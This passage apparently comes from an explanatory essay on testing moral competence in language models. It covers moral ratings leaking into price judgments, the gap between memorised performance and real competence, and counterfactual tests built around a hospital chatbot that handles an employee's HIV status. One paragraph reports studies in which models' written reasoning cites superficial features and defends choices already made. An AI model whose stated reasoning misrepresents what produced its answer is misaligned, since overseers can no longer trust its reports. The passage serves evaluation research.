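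Several models, including closed ones such as GPT-5.4 nano, also seemed to confuse morality with price. The researchers added an irrelevant object to each sentence, such as a watch on the wrist of a nurse at a kidney donation, and asked the models to rate the economic value of the whole sentence. The models gave higher ratings when the action was morally better. This result is harder to interpret, because a donated kidney is arguably worth more than a watch. The researchers also compared the models' ratings with shop prices, not with people's answers to the same question.

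When Cho and colleagues intervened on the models' internal direction for morality, the confusion went away, so the moral representation seems to have caused it. These models can tell good actions from bad ones about as well as people can, but unlike in the proofreader's case, the difference affects how they judge the commas.

### Moral performance and moral competence

A model's moral performance is how good its answers are by moral standards. Its moral competence is its ability to reach good answers by responding to the considerations that make them good. A student who has memorised the answers to an ethics exam may perform better on it than one who understands the subject, but the memorised answers don't cover new cases.

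Accuracy on labelled scenarios measures performance but is little evidence of competence, partly because whoever wrote the scenario has already picked out the facts that matter. Suppose an employer asks a hospital's chatbot to summarise an employee's medical file. The fourth page records that she has HIV, and nobody mentions privacy. Before weighing any values, a competent adviser has to notice that the fact is sensitive and that the employer may have no right to it.

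The everyday tasks used by Arunasalam and colleagues come closer to this than most tests do. One asks for a summary of a news article about a virtual-reality headset, to see how the model treats privacy. If the summary leaves privacy out, the model may have missed the issue or judged that something else mattered more in a short text. A researcher could separate these possibilities by asking the model afterwards whether the article raised any moral concerns. If it then names privacy at once, it has the criterion but did not apply it unprompted.

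A model's written reasoning does not always show what produced its answer. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models reason step by step, the models followed the underlying value even less often, 25 per cent of the time instead of 30, and their reasoning often cited the superficial features. Trhlik and colleagues found that models writing a news article committed to an option about halfway through their reasoning, while models answering the bare question did so in the final third. Anything a model writes after that point may be defending a choice it has already made, as people often do.

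A better test is to change the facts that the model cites. Suppose the chatbot withholds the diagnosis and explains that the employee asked the hospital to keep it confidential. A researcher can delete the employee's request from the file and ask again. The researcher can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the employer's grammar, and check that the answer stays the same. If the chatbot discloses the diagnosis only when the request is missing, the request was probably why it withheld the diagnosis. If it withholds the diagnosis either way, another reason may have been enough, such as a general rule about medical records, and the researcher would have to vary that too.
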